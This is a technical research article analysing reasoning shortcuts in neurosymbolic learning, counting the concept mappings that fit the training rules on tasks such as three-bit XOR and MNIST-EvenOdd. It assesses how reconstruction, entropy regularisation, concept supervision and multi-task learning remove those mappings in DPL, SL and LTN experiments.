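For three-bit XOR with all eight combinations, countrss gives a count of 24 mappings, far below 65,536, because the form $c = A g$ excludes most of the mappings available to an unrestricted extractor. The figure of 24 fits a class in which each predicted bit is paired with a different true bit. There are 3! = 6 ways to pair the bits, and each predicted bit can copy its true bit, flip it, always be 0 or always be 1, which gives 6 × $4^3$ = 384 candidates. To preserve the XOR, every bit must be copied or flipped, with an even number of flips. Each pairing allows four ways to do this, so 6 × 4 = 24 mappings preserve the XOR (author's calculation). One of these is the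 intended mapping, and the other 23 are shortcuts.

The same reading reproduces the other counts that Bortolotti and colleagues report. For the AND of three bits, which is 1 only if all three are 1, they report 6 optima when training covers all combinations of the bits. With one training example, XOR has 192 optima, and AND has 48 if the example is positive and 336 if it is negative.

| What the extractor can do on three-bit XOR | Candidate mappings | Deterministic optima |
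|---|---|---|
| Read all three bits together | 16,777,216 | 65,536 |
| Base each predicted bit on a different true bit, in any order | 384 | 24 |
| Read each bit in its own place with its own network | 64 | 4 |
| Read each bit with one shared network | 4 | 1 |

A count therefore means little unless we know which class of extractor it applies to. Bortolotti and colleagues conclude from counts of 24 for XOR and 6 for AND that XOR is more ambiguous. For an unrestricted extractor, the ranking is reversed. Seven of the eight combinations have the AND label 0, so AND has $7^7$ = 823,543 optima, more than twelve times as many as XOR (author's calculation).

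### MNIST-EvenOdd solved in full

On MNIST-EvenOdd, some shortcuts survive disentanglement, like the two shown earlier. If one shared network reads each digit, its readings $\alpha(0), \dots, \alpha(9)$ must satisfy eight equations:

$$\alpha(0)+\alpha(6)=6,\quad \alpha(2)+\alpha(8)=10,\quad \alpha(4)+\alpha(6)=10,\quad \alpha(4)+\alpha(8)=12,$$

$$\alpha(1)+\alpha(5)=6,\quad \alpha(3)+\alpha(7)=10,\quad \alpha(1)+\alpha(9)=10,\quad \alpha(3)+\alpha(9)=12.$$

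The even and odd digits share no equation, so each side has its own solutions. For the even side, write $t = \alpha(8)$. The remaining readings follow:

$$\alpha(4) = 12 - t,\quad \alpha(2) = 10 - t,\quad \alpha(6) = t - 2,\quad \alpha(0) = 8 - t.$$

All readings must lie between 0 and 9. The value of $\alpha(4)$ requires $t \geq 3$, and the value of $\alpha(0)$ requires $t \leq 8$, so $t$ has six admissible values. For the odd side, write $u = \alpha(9)$:

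$$\alpha(1) = 10 - u,\quad \alpha(3) = 12 - u,\quad \alpha(5) = u - 4,\quad \alpha(7) = u - 2.$$

Here $\alpha(5)$ requires $u \geq 4$, and $u$ is a digit, so $u$ can again take six values, from 4 to 9. In total, 6 × 6 = 36 mappings fit every training sum, and 35 of them are shortcuts (author's calculation).

Marconato and colleagues get 7 · 7 = 49 instead in their appendix. They start from ten values for $\alpha(8)$ and exclude 0, 1 and 3. But 3 is admissible, since it gives the readings 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3 for 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and all four sums are correct. They should have excluded 2 and 9 rather than 3, because $\alpha(8) = 2$ makes $\alpha(4)$ equal to 10 and $\alpha(8) = 9$ makes $\alpha(0)$ equal to −1.

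The table lists all solutions by the shift introduced earlier, which is added to low digits and subtracted from high ones. A mapping takes its even digits from one row and its odd digits from the same row or any other.

| Shift | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (intended) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
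| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Shifting the even digits by 3 and the odd digits by 2 gives a mapping that uses only the digits 3, 5 and 7. It maps 4 + 8 to 7 + 5 and 3 + 9 to 5 + 7, and it maps 0, 1, 5 and 6 all to 3. The only other solution that uses three digits is the one described earlier, with 2, 4 and 6.

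The number of solutions again depends on the architecture. An extractor that reads both images together has about $2.5 \times 10^{14}$ optimal ways to map the 16 training pairs. Two separate networks, one for each position, have $6^4$ = 1,296 optimal mappings, and a single shared network has 36 (author's calculations). All the predictions below assume a shared network.

**Entropy regularisation.** Only two of the 36 mappings keep all ten digits distinct, because each side must shift by 0 or 5 and the two sides must not produce the same digits. One is the intended mapping, and the other turns every even digit into an odd one and vice versa. Merging digits always lowers entropy, so these two have the highest entropy. Their entropy is equal because each is a one-to-one renaming of the same digits. If all training pairs are equally common, the H loss is about 0.02 for both, compared with 0.53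 for the mapping onto 3, 5 and 7 (author's calculation). The loss is not zero for these two because 0, 2, 5 and 7 occur half as often in training as the other digits. H should therefore work well against merged digits but fail to distinguish between the two mappings that keep all digits distinct.

**Reconstruction.** R rules out slightly fewer mappings than one might expect, because its condition applies to pairs of digits. A shift of 4 for the even digits and 0 for the odd ones maps both 0 and 8 to 4. A decoder that reconstructs both images together can still use the other digit in the pair to tell 0 from 8, since 0 + 6 becomes 4 + 2 and 4 + 8 becomes 8 + 4. Marconato and colleagues used this kind of decoder, which leaves four mappings. A decoder that reconstructs each digit only from its own concept would leave the same two as H (author's calculation).

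**Concept supervision.** Every nonzero shift changes every digit on its side, so mapping one digit correctly determines the mapping for the whole side. Marconato and colleagues annotated the digits 4 and 9, which requires $\alpha(4) = 4$ and $\alpha(9) = 9$. Both shifts must then be 0, and only the intended mapping remains. Annotating one digit would leave six mappings, but adding H would then make the intended mapping the only best one, because the annotation also rules out the full exchange, which changes the annotated digit.

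**Multi-task learning.** If the model had to predict the product of the two digits as well as their sum, the labels would determine which two digits appear in each pair, though not their order. The digit 4 occurs with both 6 and 8, so it could only be read as 4, and this would fix the other even digits. The digit 1 would fix the odd digits in the same way. Again, only the intended mapping would remain (author's calculation). Marconato and colleagues tested sum and product together on a smaller set of digits.

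### When the constraints determine the concepts

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) study more generally what makes a set of rules and examples leave only one mapping. They treat this as a constraint satisfaction problem in which the unknowns are the readings of the digits, or of other concept values, and each training equation is a constraint on them. Their main results concern mappings that use every value exactly once.

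For such mappings, they prove that a necessary condition for uniqueness is discrimination, which requires that swapping two values in a valid mapping never produces another valid mapping. The condition is not sufficient. Suppose three unknowns take the values 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. The assignments (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) are all valid. Swapping any two values in one of them breaks a constraint, so discrimination holds even though the solution is not unique.

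MNIST-EvenOdd shows the same gap. Swapping only two digits always makes at least one training sum wrong, while the full exchange, which swaps five pairs of digits at once, keeps every sum correct (author's calculation). A designer who tests a task by looking for pairs of confusable concepts would miss the shortcut that is hardest for H to remove. Takemura and colleagues describe what would be sufficient as an open problem.

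In the absence of a simple criterion, one can search for a second valid mapping by computer. Takemura and colleagues show that deciding whether one exists is hard in general (the question of uniqueness is coNP-complete) and that counting all of them is #P-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast on every task. For small tasks, the search is easy. Their solver handled each of eight rsbench domains in about half a second or less, though it stopped counting at 10,000 mappings. The results for two of the digit tasks can be checked by hand:

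| Task | Shortcuts, any mapping | Shortcuts if all digits stay distinct |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 35 | 1 |

The second row confirms the 36 and 2 mappings derived above and contradicts the figure of 49. The first row covers MNIST-Half. With a shared network, its sums fix the digits 0 and 1 and allow three readings of 2, 3 and 4: as themselves, as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. The second reading maps both 2 and 4 to 3, and the third maps both 1 and 3 to 1. Only the intended mapping keeps all five digits distinct, so H should be enough on MNIST-Half, though it is not enough on MNIST-EvenOdd (author's calculation).

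Takemura and colleagues also give a repair procedure that finds a shortcut, fixes one concept value that the shortcut gets wrong, and repeats until no shortcut is left. On MNIST-EvenOdd, it had to fix two digits, the same number that Marconato and colleagues annotated. No strategy can always succeed with fewer, because a single annotation has only ten possible answers, too few to distinguish 36 mappings. If all digits are known to be distinct, one annotation is enough.

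The driving tasks were hard to repair. On BDD-OIA, the procedure had to fix 21 values, as many as there are concepts, and on SDD-OIA it did not finish within 100 rounds. These results are weaker evidence about the real data sets than the digit results are, because Takemura and colleagues encoded each non-digit task with only two to eight synthetic examples, and the full training data would exclude more mappings.

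### Predictions for the experiments, and what a count leaves open

For MNIST-EvenOdd with a shared network, the counts give definite predictions (author's calculation).

| Mitigation | Mappings left | Should it suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | No |
| R, both digits drawn together | 4 | No |
| H | 2 tied for the highest entropy | No |
| R and H | 2 tied for the highest entropy | No |
| C on the digits 4 and 9, with or without R and H | 1 | Yes |

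H alone can still succeed by luck. If training under H always ended at one of the two best mappings, the model in each run would classify either nearly all digits correctly or nearly none, so concept F1 would be close to 100 or close to 0. A stable score in between would mean that training had ended at neither mapping.

The prediction for C is stronger, because it rules out failure at any optimum. It did not hold in the experiments by Marconato and colleagues, where C alone left concept F1 below 22 in all three frameworks. This does not refute the theorem, which describes the optima and not the path that training takes, because a model trained with C that still misclassifies most digits has not minimised all its losses.

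The counts also don't show how likely training is to produce each mapping. Only 2 of the 36 mappings use three digits, yet the best DPL and LTN runs described earlier both used exactly three. If every mapping were equally likely, this would happen about once in 324 cases (author's calculation). Two runs are little evidence, but they suggest that training tends to produce mappings that merge many digits. A mitigation can therefore fail after removing most shortcuts, or help after removing only a few, depending on whether it removes the ones that training tends to produce.

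With SL, only a rules penalty of zero would show that the model has learned one of the 36 mappings. A perfect label score is not enough, because SL's extra network can bypass the rules.

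## Experiments in which a single mitigation was enough

Marconato and colleagues ran two experiments in which a single mitigation removed every shortcut, both according to the shortcut counts and in training. Disentanglement was enough in the first experiment, and adding another task was enough in the second. On MNIST-EvenOdd, concept supervision should also have worked according to the counts, but it failed in training.

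### Disentanglement when the data contain every combination

Marconato and colleagues trained DPL, SL and LTN on three-bit XOR and on full digit addition, with every combination of concepts in the training data. For XOR, the models received bits rather than images, so the task required no perception. For addition, they received two MNIST images, and the 42,000 training examples covered all 100 digit pairs.

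Each framework had a joint version, which processed the whole input at once, and a disentangled version, which applied one shared network to each bit or image. Because the definition of a shortcut covers only models that fit the labels as well as possible, the team kept training with new random seeds until 30 models per framework reached a likelihood of at least 0.95. The table gives the percentage of these models that learned a shortcut.

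| Framework | XOR, joint | XOR, disentangled | Addition, joint | Addition, disentangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPL | 100 | 0 | 96.7 | 0 |
| SL | 100 | 0 | 82.9 | 0 |
| LTN | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The figure of 82.9 cannot come from exactly 30 models. It would fit 29 out of 35 (author's calculation), so the SL result may be based on a different number of runs.

Some of the shortcuts in the joint models were unavoidable because the tasks are symmetric. The joint network for addition has ten outputs for the left digit and ten for the right. Swapping the two groups leaves every sum unchanged, and random initial weights favour neither order. A DPL run is therefore as likely to learn the digits in reverse order as in the correct order, so on average at least half of the joint DPL models should have a shortcut, even if all of them recognise digits perfectly. The symmetry for XOR is larger and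 covers all 24 mappings that countrss found, so at most one joint DPL model in 24 should find the intended mapping (author's calculation). The published percentages don't separate harmless-looking faults, such as a reversed order, from real confusion between digits.

The zeros for DPL and LTN also follow largely from the design. A shared network that consistently misreads one digit gets the wrong sum for all 19 pairs containing it, so it cannot reach a likelihood of 0.95 (author's calculation). The filter would have removed such a model before anyone examined its concepts. For these two frameworks, the experiment confirms that a disentangled model which fits the labels has the right concepts. We cannot tell how often a disentangled model fits the labels, because Marconato and colleagues do not report how many runs they discarded.

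SL is the more informative case, because its label network can bypass the rules. None of the 30 disentangled SL models had a shortcut, but the true rate could still be as high as about 10% (95% confidence level, author's calculation).

The comparison on addition changed the network's size as well as the way it reads its input, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. The single-digit network has about 680,000 parameters and the joint network about 218,000 (author's calculation). A lack of capacity therefore can't explain why the disentangled models avoided shortcuts.

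### Why equal digits settle the matter

Disentanglement works on full addition because the training data contain every digit paired with itself. Let $\alpha(c)$ be the shared network's reading of the digit $c$. For two images of the same digit, a correct label requires

$$\alpha(c) + \alpha(c) = 2c, \quad \text{so} \quad \alpha(c) = c.$$

Each of these equations has a single unknown, so ten of them determine all ten digits. The other 90 pairs are not needed to rule out shortcuts, though they give the network more examples.

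Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, turn this argument into a general condition. They consider a single classifier that reads $M$ inputs, and a known rule $\sigma$ that computes the label from the $M$ readings. The rule is $M$-unambiguous if, for any two different values $y$ and $y'$,

$$\sigma(y, \dots, y) \neq \sigma(y', \dots, y').$$

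The condition is necessary because the data might contain only one kind of input. If every image shows a 4 and the rule gives the same label to an example made up of 4s as to one made up of 7s, training cannot correct a classifier that reads 4 as 7. The condition is also sufficient for learning when the classifier can fit the labels perfectly and the inputs of each example are drawn independently. Suppose a classifier reads 4 as 7 in a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of all images. A pair contains two such images with probability $\varepsilon^2$, and the predicted label is then wrong. Given enough data, frequent misreadings therefore always cause label errors.

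Sums and products both satisfy the condition, since different digits $y$ give different values of $2y$ and of $y^2$. Sums give a stronger guarantee. Changing one digit always changes the sum, so the digit error shrinks in proportion to the label error, but a product with one zero digit stays at zero whatever the other digit is. For two digits, the general bound on the digit error shrinks only with the square root of the label error, so a label error of 1 in 10,000 could go with a digit error of around 1 in 100, up to a constant factor.

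XOR satisfies the condition only for an odd number of bits. With three bits, 000 has the label 0 and 111 has the label 1. With two bits, 00 and 11 both have the label 0, so a shared network that flips every bit still gets every label right. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2025) uses this two-bit task, with MNIST images of 0 and 1, to discuss what to do when shortcuts can't be avoided. Disentanglement was enough for three-bit XOR but would not have been enough for two or four bits.

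Using digits up to 9 does not rule out shortcuts if the rule is still XOR. Upreti and Belle (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Weak Supervision*, trained a single classifier to read both digits in 2,000 pairs labelled with their sum, their product or their bitwise XOR, which compares the binary digits of the two numbers. For each pair, the model received three candidate labels, one of them correct. Over 20 seeds, the predicted digits gave the right label for about 96% of the validation pairs under all three rules. Under XOR, however, the classifier could have misread every digit and still scored this well. Swapping 0 with 1, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, 6 with 7 and 8 with 9 preserves the XOR of all 100 possible pairs, and it is the only shortcut available when the same classifier reads both digits (author's calculation).

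Even a suitable rule can allow shortcuts if the training pairs don't rule them out. Takemura and colleagues give an example with the digits 0 to 3 and only two training sums, 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. Eight one-to-one mappings satisfy both sums. Adding 0 + 0 = 0 and 1 + 1 = 2 would leave only the intended mapping (author's calculation). MNIST-EvenOdd has no pairs of equal digits, and its pairs are selected rather than drawn independently, so the guarantee from Wang and colleagues doesn't apply to it. All the models Marconato and colleagues trained on that task were disentangled, but they still learned shortcuts.

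Disentanglement would not remove the shortcuts on Kand-Logic either, because a network that reads one object at a time can still represent all 72 mappings that fit the rule (author's calculation). *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) distinguishes two forms of disentanglement on this task, processing each object separately and using separate branches of the network for shape and colour. In its comparisons, combining both forms with pretraining was generally the second-best mitigation.

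### Adding a second task

The multi-task experiment used a much smaller problem, MNIST-AddMul. Its training inputs show only three digit pairs: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. The models, all disentangled, had to predict the sum, the product or both. The dataset has 1,680 training examples and 240 test examples.

The three sums give the equations

$$\alpha(0) + \alpha(1) = 1, \quad \alpha(0) + \alpha(2) = 2, \quad \alpha(1) + \alpha(3) = 4.$$

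The first equation allows $\alpha(0)$ to be 0 or 1, and either choice determines the other readings. Choosing 0 gives the intended mapping, while 1 gives $\alpha(1) = 0$, $\alpha(2) = 1$ and $\alpha(3) = 4$, which misreads all four digits.

The three products give

$$\alpha(0)\,\alpha(1) = 0, \quad \alpha(0)\,\alpha(2) = 0, \quad \alpha(1)\,\alpha(3) = 3.$$

The last equation implies that the digits 1 and 3 are either read correctly or swapped. Either way, $\alpha(1)$ is nonzero, so $\alpha(0)$ must be zero. The second equation then holds for any value of $\alpha(2)$. Marconato and colleagues count 2 · 4 = 8 mappings, which allows four readings of the digit 2, but their network has ten outputs, so 2 · 10 = 20 mappings fit the products (author's calculation).

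Only one mapping satisfies both tasks. The products require $\alpha(0) = 0$, and the sums then require $\alpha(1) = 1$, $\alpha(2) = 2$ and $\alpha(3) = 3$. The table shows where each kind of shortcut fails.

| Readings of 0, 1, 2, 3 | Sums | Products |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 (intended) | All correct | All correct |
| 1, 0, 1, 4 | All correct | Wrong for 0 × 2 and 1 × 3 |
| 0, 1, any digit except 2, 3 | Wrong for 0 + 2 | All correct |
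| 0, 3, any digit, 1 | Wrong for 0 + 1, and for 0 + 2 unless 2 is read correctly | All correct |

The trained models followed the equations closely when they had both tasks. The scores are means and standard deviations over ten runs.

| Training task | DPL: label F1 | DPL: concept F1 | SL: label F1 | SL: concept F1 | LTN: label F1 | LTN: concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 68.1 ± 6.7 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 99.5 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 67.4 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
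| Product only | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 37.6 ± 0.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 76.1 ± 11.7 | 98.1 ± 0.5 | 78.1 ± 0.4 |
| Both | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 98.3 ± 0.2 | 98.3 ± 0.2 |

With the sum alone, only two mappings fit, the correct one and one shortcut, but concept F1 was about zero in all three frameworks. Having only one possible shortcut therefore did not protect the models. The shortcut maps both 0 and 2 to 1, so this result fits the earlier sign that training favours mappings that merge digits.

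DPL and LTN did not quite reach that shortcut. Their label F1 of about 68 is close to the 67 that a model would score with two of the three sums right (author's calculation), but the confusion matrices show an additional failure on the digit 3. By the strict definition, these models were badly trained as well as wrong about the concepts. The second task fixed an optimisation problem as well as removing a shortcut, so the improvement from adding it is harder to interpret.

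Training on the product alone produced clearer shortcuts. DPL predicted every product correctly, but its best run classified only the digit 0 correctly, which matches the mapping that exchanges 1 and 3. The best SL and LTN runs classified 0, 1 and 3 correctly but never 2, as expected when the labels carry no information about 2.

The small standard deviations for the product are puzzling. The network's outputs for 1 and 3 are interchangeable in this task, so independent random starts should swap them in about half the runs, and concept F1 should vary widely. But it hardly varied for DPL or LTN, which suggests that the ten runs may have shared a starting point or some other source of randomness (author's calculation). If so, the ± values in the table understate how much results would differ between independent runs. The result for both tasks is less affected by this problem because only one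 mapping remains, whatever the starting point.

The second task was enough here because 0 and 1 each appear in two of the pairs. This overlap determines their readings and, through them, those of 2 and 3. The two-example training set from the overview has no such overlap, so shortcuts remained there even with both the sum and the product. The choice of examples for the second task also matters. If the models had seen the product only for 0 and 1, the shortcut from the sum task would have remained, since 1 × 0 is also 0 (author's calculation).

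Multi-task learning also relied on disentanglement in this experiment. A network that read both images together could swap the two digits in any of the three pairs independently and still fit both tasks. That gives $2^3 = 8$ possible mappings, seven of them shortcuts (author's calculation). Marconato and colleagues did not test such a network.

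## All combinations of three mitigations on MNIST-EvenOdd

On MNIST-EvenOdd, annotating the digits 4 and 9 leaves the intended mapping as the only optimum, so concept supervision (C) should work there on its own. Marconato and colleagues (2023) tested this, along with reconstruction (R) and entropy regularisation (H), in their central experiment. They trained DPL, SL and LTN with no mitigation, with each of the three alone, and with every combination of them. Eight settings in three frameworks, with ten runs each, make 240 models (author's calculation). All the models were also disentangled, which is a fourth mitigation, so any failures occurred despite it.

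C was not a light touch in this experiment. It covered only two digits, but it covered every training example in which they occur, as *Right for the Right Reasons* points out. Half of the 16 digit pairs contain a 4 or a 9, so about 3,360 of the 6,720 training examples carried an annotation (author's calculation). The rules then have to carry the information to the other eight digits:

| Distance from an annotation | Digits | Sums that determine them |
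|---|---|---|
| Annotated | 4, 9 | none needed |
| One sum away | 6, 8, 1, 3 | 4 + 6, 4 + 8, 1 + 9, 3 + 9 |
| Two sums away | 0, 2, 5, 7 | 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 1 + 5, 3 + 7 |

The four digits that are two sums away are also the rarest in the training data.

### Concept scores

Marconato and colleagues use a concept F1 of about 95 as a rough threshold for success, and no single mitigation came close. The best single mitigation was H in LTN, at 53.9, and C in SL, at 21.5. In DPL, R, H and C each left the score near 0. The table gives the mean concept F1 for the settings that partly succeeded in SL and LTN.

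| Framework | Mitigation | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LTN | H | 53.9 |
| LTN | R and H | 38.1 |
| SL | C | 21.5 |
| SL | R and C | 61.5 |
| SL | R, H and C | 47.2 |

Adding a mitigation sometimes lowered the score. Adding R to H lowered LTN's score by 15.8 points, and adding H to R and C lowered SL's by 14.3. The counting theory does not explain these drops, because an added condition can only remove mappings and the intended mapping meets all the conditions. H favors the mappings with the highest entropy rather than setting a strict condition, but the intended mapping ties for the highest entropy on this task.

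Chance may account for part of the drops in SL and LTN. With ten runs per setting, by my calculation, a drop of 15.8 is significant at the 5% level only if the standard deviation of scores within a setting is below about 17, and a drop of 14.3 only if it is below about 15. In the 2025 repetition by *Right for the Right Reasons*, only the drop in SL reappeared, so I would put more weight on that one.

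### How much the mitigations gain from each other

The scores of the pairs are easier to interpret after subtracting what each member achieves alone. Write $F$ for the mean concept F1 of a setting. The interaction of two mitigations $A$ and $B$ is

$$I(A, B) = F_{A+B} - F_A - F_B + F_{\text{none}}.$$

The interaction is zero if the pair's gain equals the sum of the two separate gains, and positive if it is larger. The table gives the interactions with C, in points of concept F1 (author's calculation).

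| Pair | DPL | SL | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| H and C | about +88 | about +20 | about +45 |
| R and C | about +2 | about +40 | about 0 |

In DPL, H and C are each nearly useless alone, so the interaction accounts for nearly the whole score of the pair. In LTN, H alone accounts for about half of the pair's score. Its 53.9 points and the interaction of 45 add up to 98.9, so C alone can add only about a point. In SL, R and C together score exactly 40 points more than C alone, which is the size of the interaction, so R alone gained practically nothing there either.

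The interactions compare settings that the team tuned separately, mainly by label F1. This matters for LTN, where the weight of C was only 0.01 both with C alone and with R and C, so C was nearly switched off in both settings. The interaction of zero between R and C is therefore weak evidence of how the two would work together at a higher weight. If the runs with H and C used a larger weight for C, some of the +45 is due to C rather than to the combination.

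Still, the figure for DPL is hard to reconcile with the idea that mitigations work by removing shortcuts. C alone leaves one mapping, and so do H and C together. Adding H to C removed no optima but raised concept F1 from near 0 to a high value, so it must have changed where training ended up.

### Which digits fail

Each confusion matrix that Marconato and colleagues published comes from the run with the best label F1 in its setting and is not an average. Without further mitigation, the matrices for DPL and LTN have three non-empty columns, so at least seven digits fail completely in those runs. The mean scores allow some further inferences about the settings with a mitigation.

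SL with C has a measured concept F1 of 21.5. A model that read 4 and 9 perfectly and every other digit wrongly would score 20 (author's calculation), so SL probably learned the two annotated digits and almost nothing else. It seems not to have worked out even 6, 8, 1 and 3, the digits that appear in sums with 4 or 9.

DPL did worse, since it failed on the annotated digits themselves, 4 and 9, even though it was trained with the correct labels for thousands of these images. A model that reads every 4 and 9 correctly has a concept F1 of at least 8 (author's calculation, assuming that all 16 pairs are equally common in the test set). The score is lowest when the model reads all other images as 4 or 9 and the two readings are equally common. A score near 0 is therefore impossible unless the model misreads some 4s or 9s.

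For H in LTN, the score of 53.9 has two possible explanations. The runs may have split about evenly between the two mappings with the highest entropy, which are the intended one and the full exchange of even and odd digits, or a typical run may have got about half the digits right. Either could give a mean of about 50. As an example of the second, an extractor can read all the odd digits correctly and shift the even ones by 4, which turns 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 into 4, 6, 8, 2 and 4. All training sums remain correct, and concept F1 is exactly 50 (author's calculation).

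Concept collapse can separate these two explanations, because the intended mapping and the full exchange both use all ten digits, while the half-correct mapping uses nine. The 2023 results do not include collapse, but *Right for the Right Reasons* reports it for its repetition of the experiment. There, LTN with H had a similar concept F1 of 55 and a mean collapse of 8. This collapse is close to the half-correct mapping's 10 and cannot come from runs that all ended at the two best mappings. So in LTN, H probably stopped the model from using only three digits but left one half of the digits shifted.

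### Does H prevent merging, and does C choose among the rest?

This suggests that H moves training away from mappings that merge many digits, and C then determines which of the remaining mappings the model learns. Annotating one even and one odd digit provides the supervision required to correct the half-correct mapping.

The collapse scores from the repetition provide a test of the first half of this explanation. The last column gives the collapse a model would have if it had reached an optimum (author's calculation).

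| Mitigation | DPL | SL | LTN | At an optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 70 | 70 | 70 | at most 10 |
| H | 70 | 70 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 71 | 0 |
| R and H | 63 | 70 | 21 | 0 |
| R and C | 70 | 47 | 70 | 0 |
| H and C | 3 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| R, H and C | 2 | 50 | 4 | 0 |

The explanation fits LTN very well. In the repetition, collapse was 79 without mitigation and 8 with H alone, and C removed nearly all the remaining errors.

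The explanation doesn't fit DPL in this simple form. H alone leaves DPL's collapse at 70, the value for a model that uses three digits, so there is no varied set of mappings for C to choose from. Collapse disappears only when H and C are combined. DPL seems to need both at once, either to escape the merged mapping or to avoid reaching it.

R is the clearest failure in the table. The four mappings that satisfy both the sums and R use at least nine digits each (author's calculation), but the models trained with R used three, so these models cannot have minimised R as the theory describes it. Information about the digits may have leaked into the style code, or the optimisation may have been poor. The collapse scores don't show which.

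### Why C alone can stall

Marconato and colleagues state in their appendix that C leaves a single optimum on this task, so the models with C alone, whose concept F1 stayed below 22, had not reached it. The network has enough capacity, since in DPL and LTN the same kind of extractor learns nearly all the digits when H is added to C. There are also enough annotated images, so the remaining explanation is the path that training takes.

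A small calculation shows how training can get stuck (author's calculation). Suppose a DPL model has settled on the shortcut that uses only 3, 5 and 7. It reads 4 as 7 and 8 as 5, which gives the correct sum of 12. C now pulls the reading of 4 towards the correct value. Let $q$ be the probability of that correct reading, with the remaining probability on 7 and all other digits unchanged. The pair 4 + 8 then receives its correct label only with probability $1 - q$, because 4 + 5 is 9. If C has the weight $w$, the loss for an example that contains a 4 is

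$$-\log(1 - q) - w \log q,$$

which is smallest at

$$q = \frac{w}{1 + w}.$$

With $w = 1$, the probability the model gives the correct reading settles at one half. With $w = 0.01$, it settles at about 1%, and this is also true if the rule loss is linear in $q$, as in a simple version of LTN. The small tuned weight is therefore enough to explain why C had no effect in that framework.

The reading of 4 could move further if the reading of 8 moved with it. But 8 also occurs with 2, and because the shortcut reads 2 as 5, its reading of 8 still gives the correct sum for 2 + 8. The pairs 4 + 8 and 2 + 8 are equally common. Starting from the shortcut, the reading of 8 begins to move towards its correct value only if $q$ exceeds 2/3, which requires a weight above 2. At lower weights, the label loss keeps the reading of 8 where it is, which limits how far the reading of 4 can move.

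H changes this balance, because its gradient is steepest for values that the model never uses. With H at a weight of 1 and no C, the probability of reading 8 correctly settles at around 3%, if nothing else changes. This is far too little to change the model's most probable reading, so collapse remains at 70, as in DPL. Adding C at a weight of 1 raises that probability to around 17%. Changing the readings of 4 and 2 then adds less to the loss, and each change makes the next easier. H alone could not start this process in the right direction, because it rewards the use of any neglected value, correct or not.

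The calculation assumes that the model has already learned the shortcut and that its classification of each digit can change independently of the others. Real training starts from random weights, and changing how the network classifies one digit also changes how it classifies similar shapes. The calculation shows that a unique optimum is compatible with the observed failure, but it does not prove that training failed in this way.

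Other work supports the point that learning dynamics need their own explanation. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) also uses MNIST-EvenOdd as its example and argues that standard gradient-based training has no mechanism for escaping a shortcut, because the shortcut is an optimum of the label likelihood. Under C, the shortcut is no longer an optimum of the full loss, but the calculation above suggests that training can still get stuck there.

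*Right for the Right Reasons* attributes the weakness to the gradient. In a standard network, the update for an image without a concept annotation depends only on how well the predictions satisfy the rules, not on whether the image resembles an annotated one. An annotated 4 therefore helps with an unannotated 6 only through the sum constraint, which the predictions already satisfy.

Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, distinguishes the alternative readings that rules permit from those that training selects. In experiments on MNIST arithmetic with ten random seeds per task, all 94 shortcuts occurred at a single label value, the one affected by multiplication by zero. Twelve other label values permitted alternative readings that the architecture could represent, but none produced a shortcut. Xu defines a shortcut as an error on a single example that leaves its label unchanged,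 rather than a fixed mapping for all the digits, so the figures don't transfer to MNIST-EvenOdd. They do show that permitted alternatives can differ greatly in how often training finds them.

### Why the frameworks respond differently

For addition, DPL and SL score the rules in the same way and differ mainly in SL's extra label layer. Marconato and colleagues conjecture that this layer is probably why SL responds more weakly to some mitigations, but the loss weights also differed between the frameworks.

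The scores fit the conjecture rather well. In DPL, correcting the reading of 4 immediately lowers label accuracy, which can stop C from having any effect. In SL, the extra layer can learn that the concept scores for 4 and 5 together mean 12. The annotated digits can then be corrected without lowering label accuracy, which would explain why C alone achieved more in SL than in DPL. But the extra layer would also make it harder for C to correct the other digits. If SL reads 4 and 9 correctly and misreads the rest, the predicted digits cannot add up to the label in every training pair, but only the penalty registers the error. This explanation is an inference from the scores, not a result that Marconato and colleagues report.

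The looser link may also explain why H has so little effect in SL. H averages the predictions over many images, so a model can satisfy it by predicting different digits for different images or by giving uncertain predictions for every image. Uncertain concepts directly lower the label probability in DPL, but the extra layer in SL can still extract the label from them as long as the scores differ slightly between digits. The collapse of 50 in SL with H and C, against 3 in DPL, is compatible with this, since collapse counts only the most probable reading.

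I find the +40 for R and C in SL harder to explain. Perhaps R can separate digits only after something else has broken up the merged mapping. C partly did that in SL, where collapse fell to 60 in the repetition, but not in DPL or LTN, where R added almost nothing. This is a guess, and the drop after adding H shows that SL doesn't always improve when another mitigation pushes it towards distinct digits.

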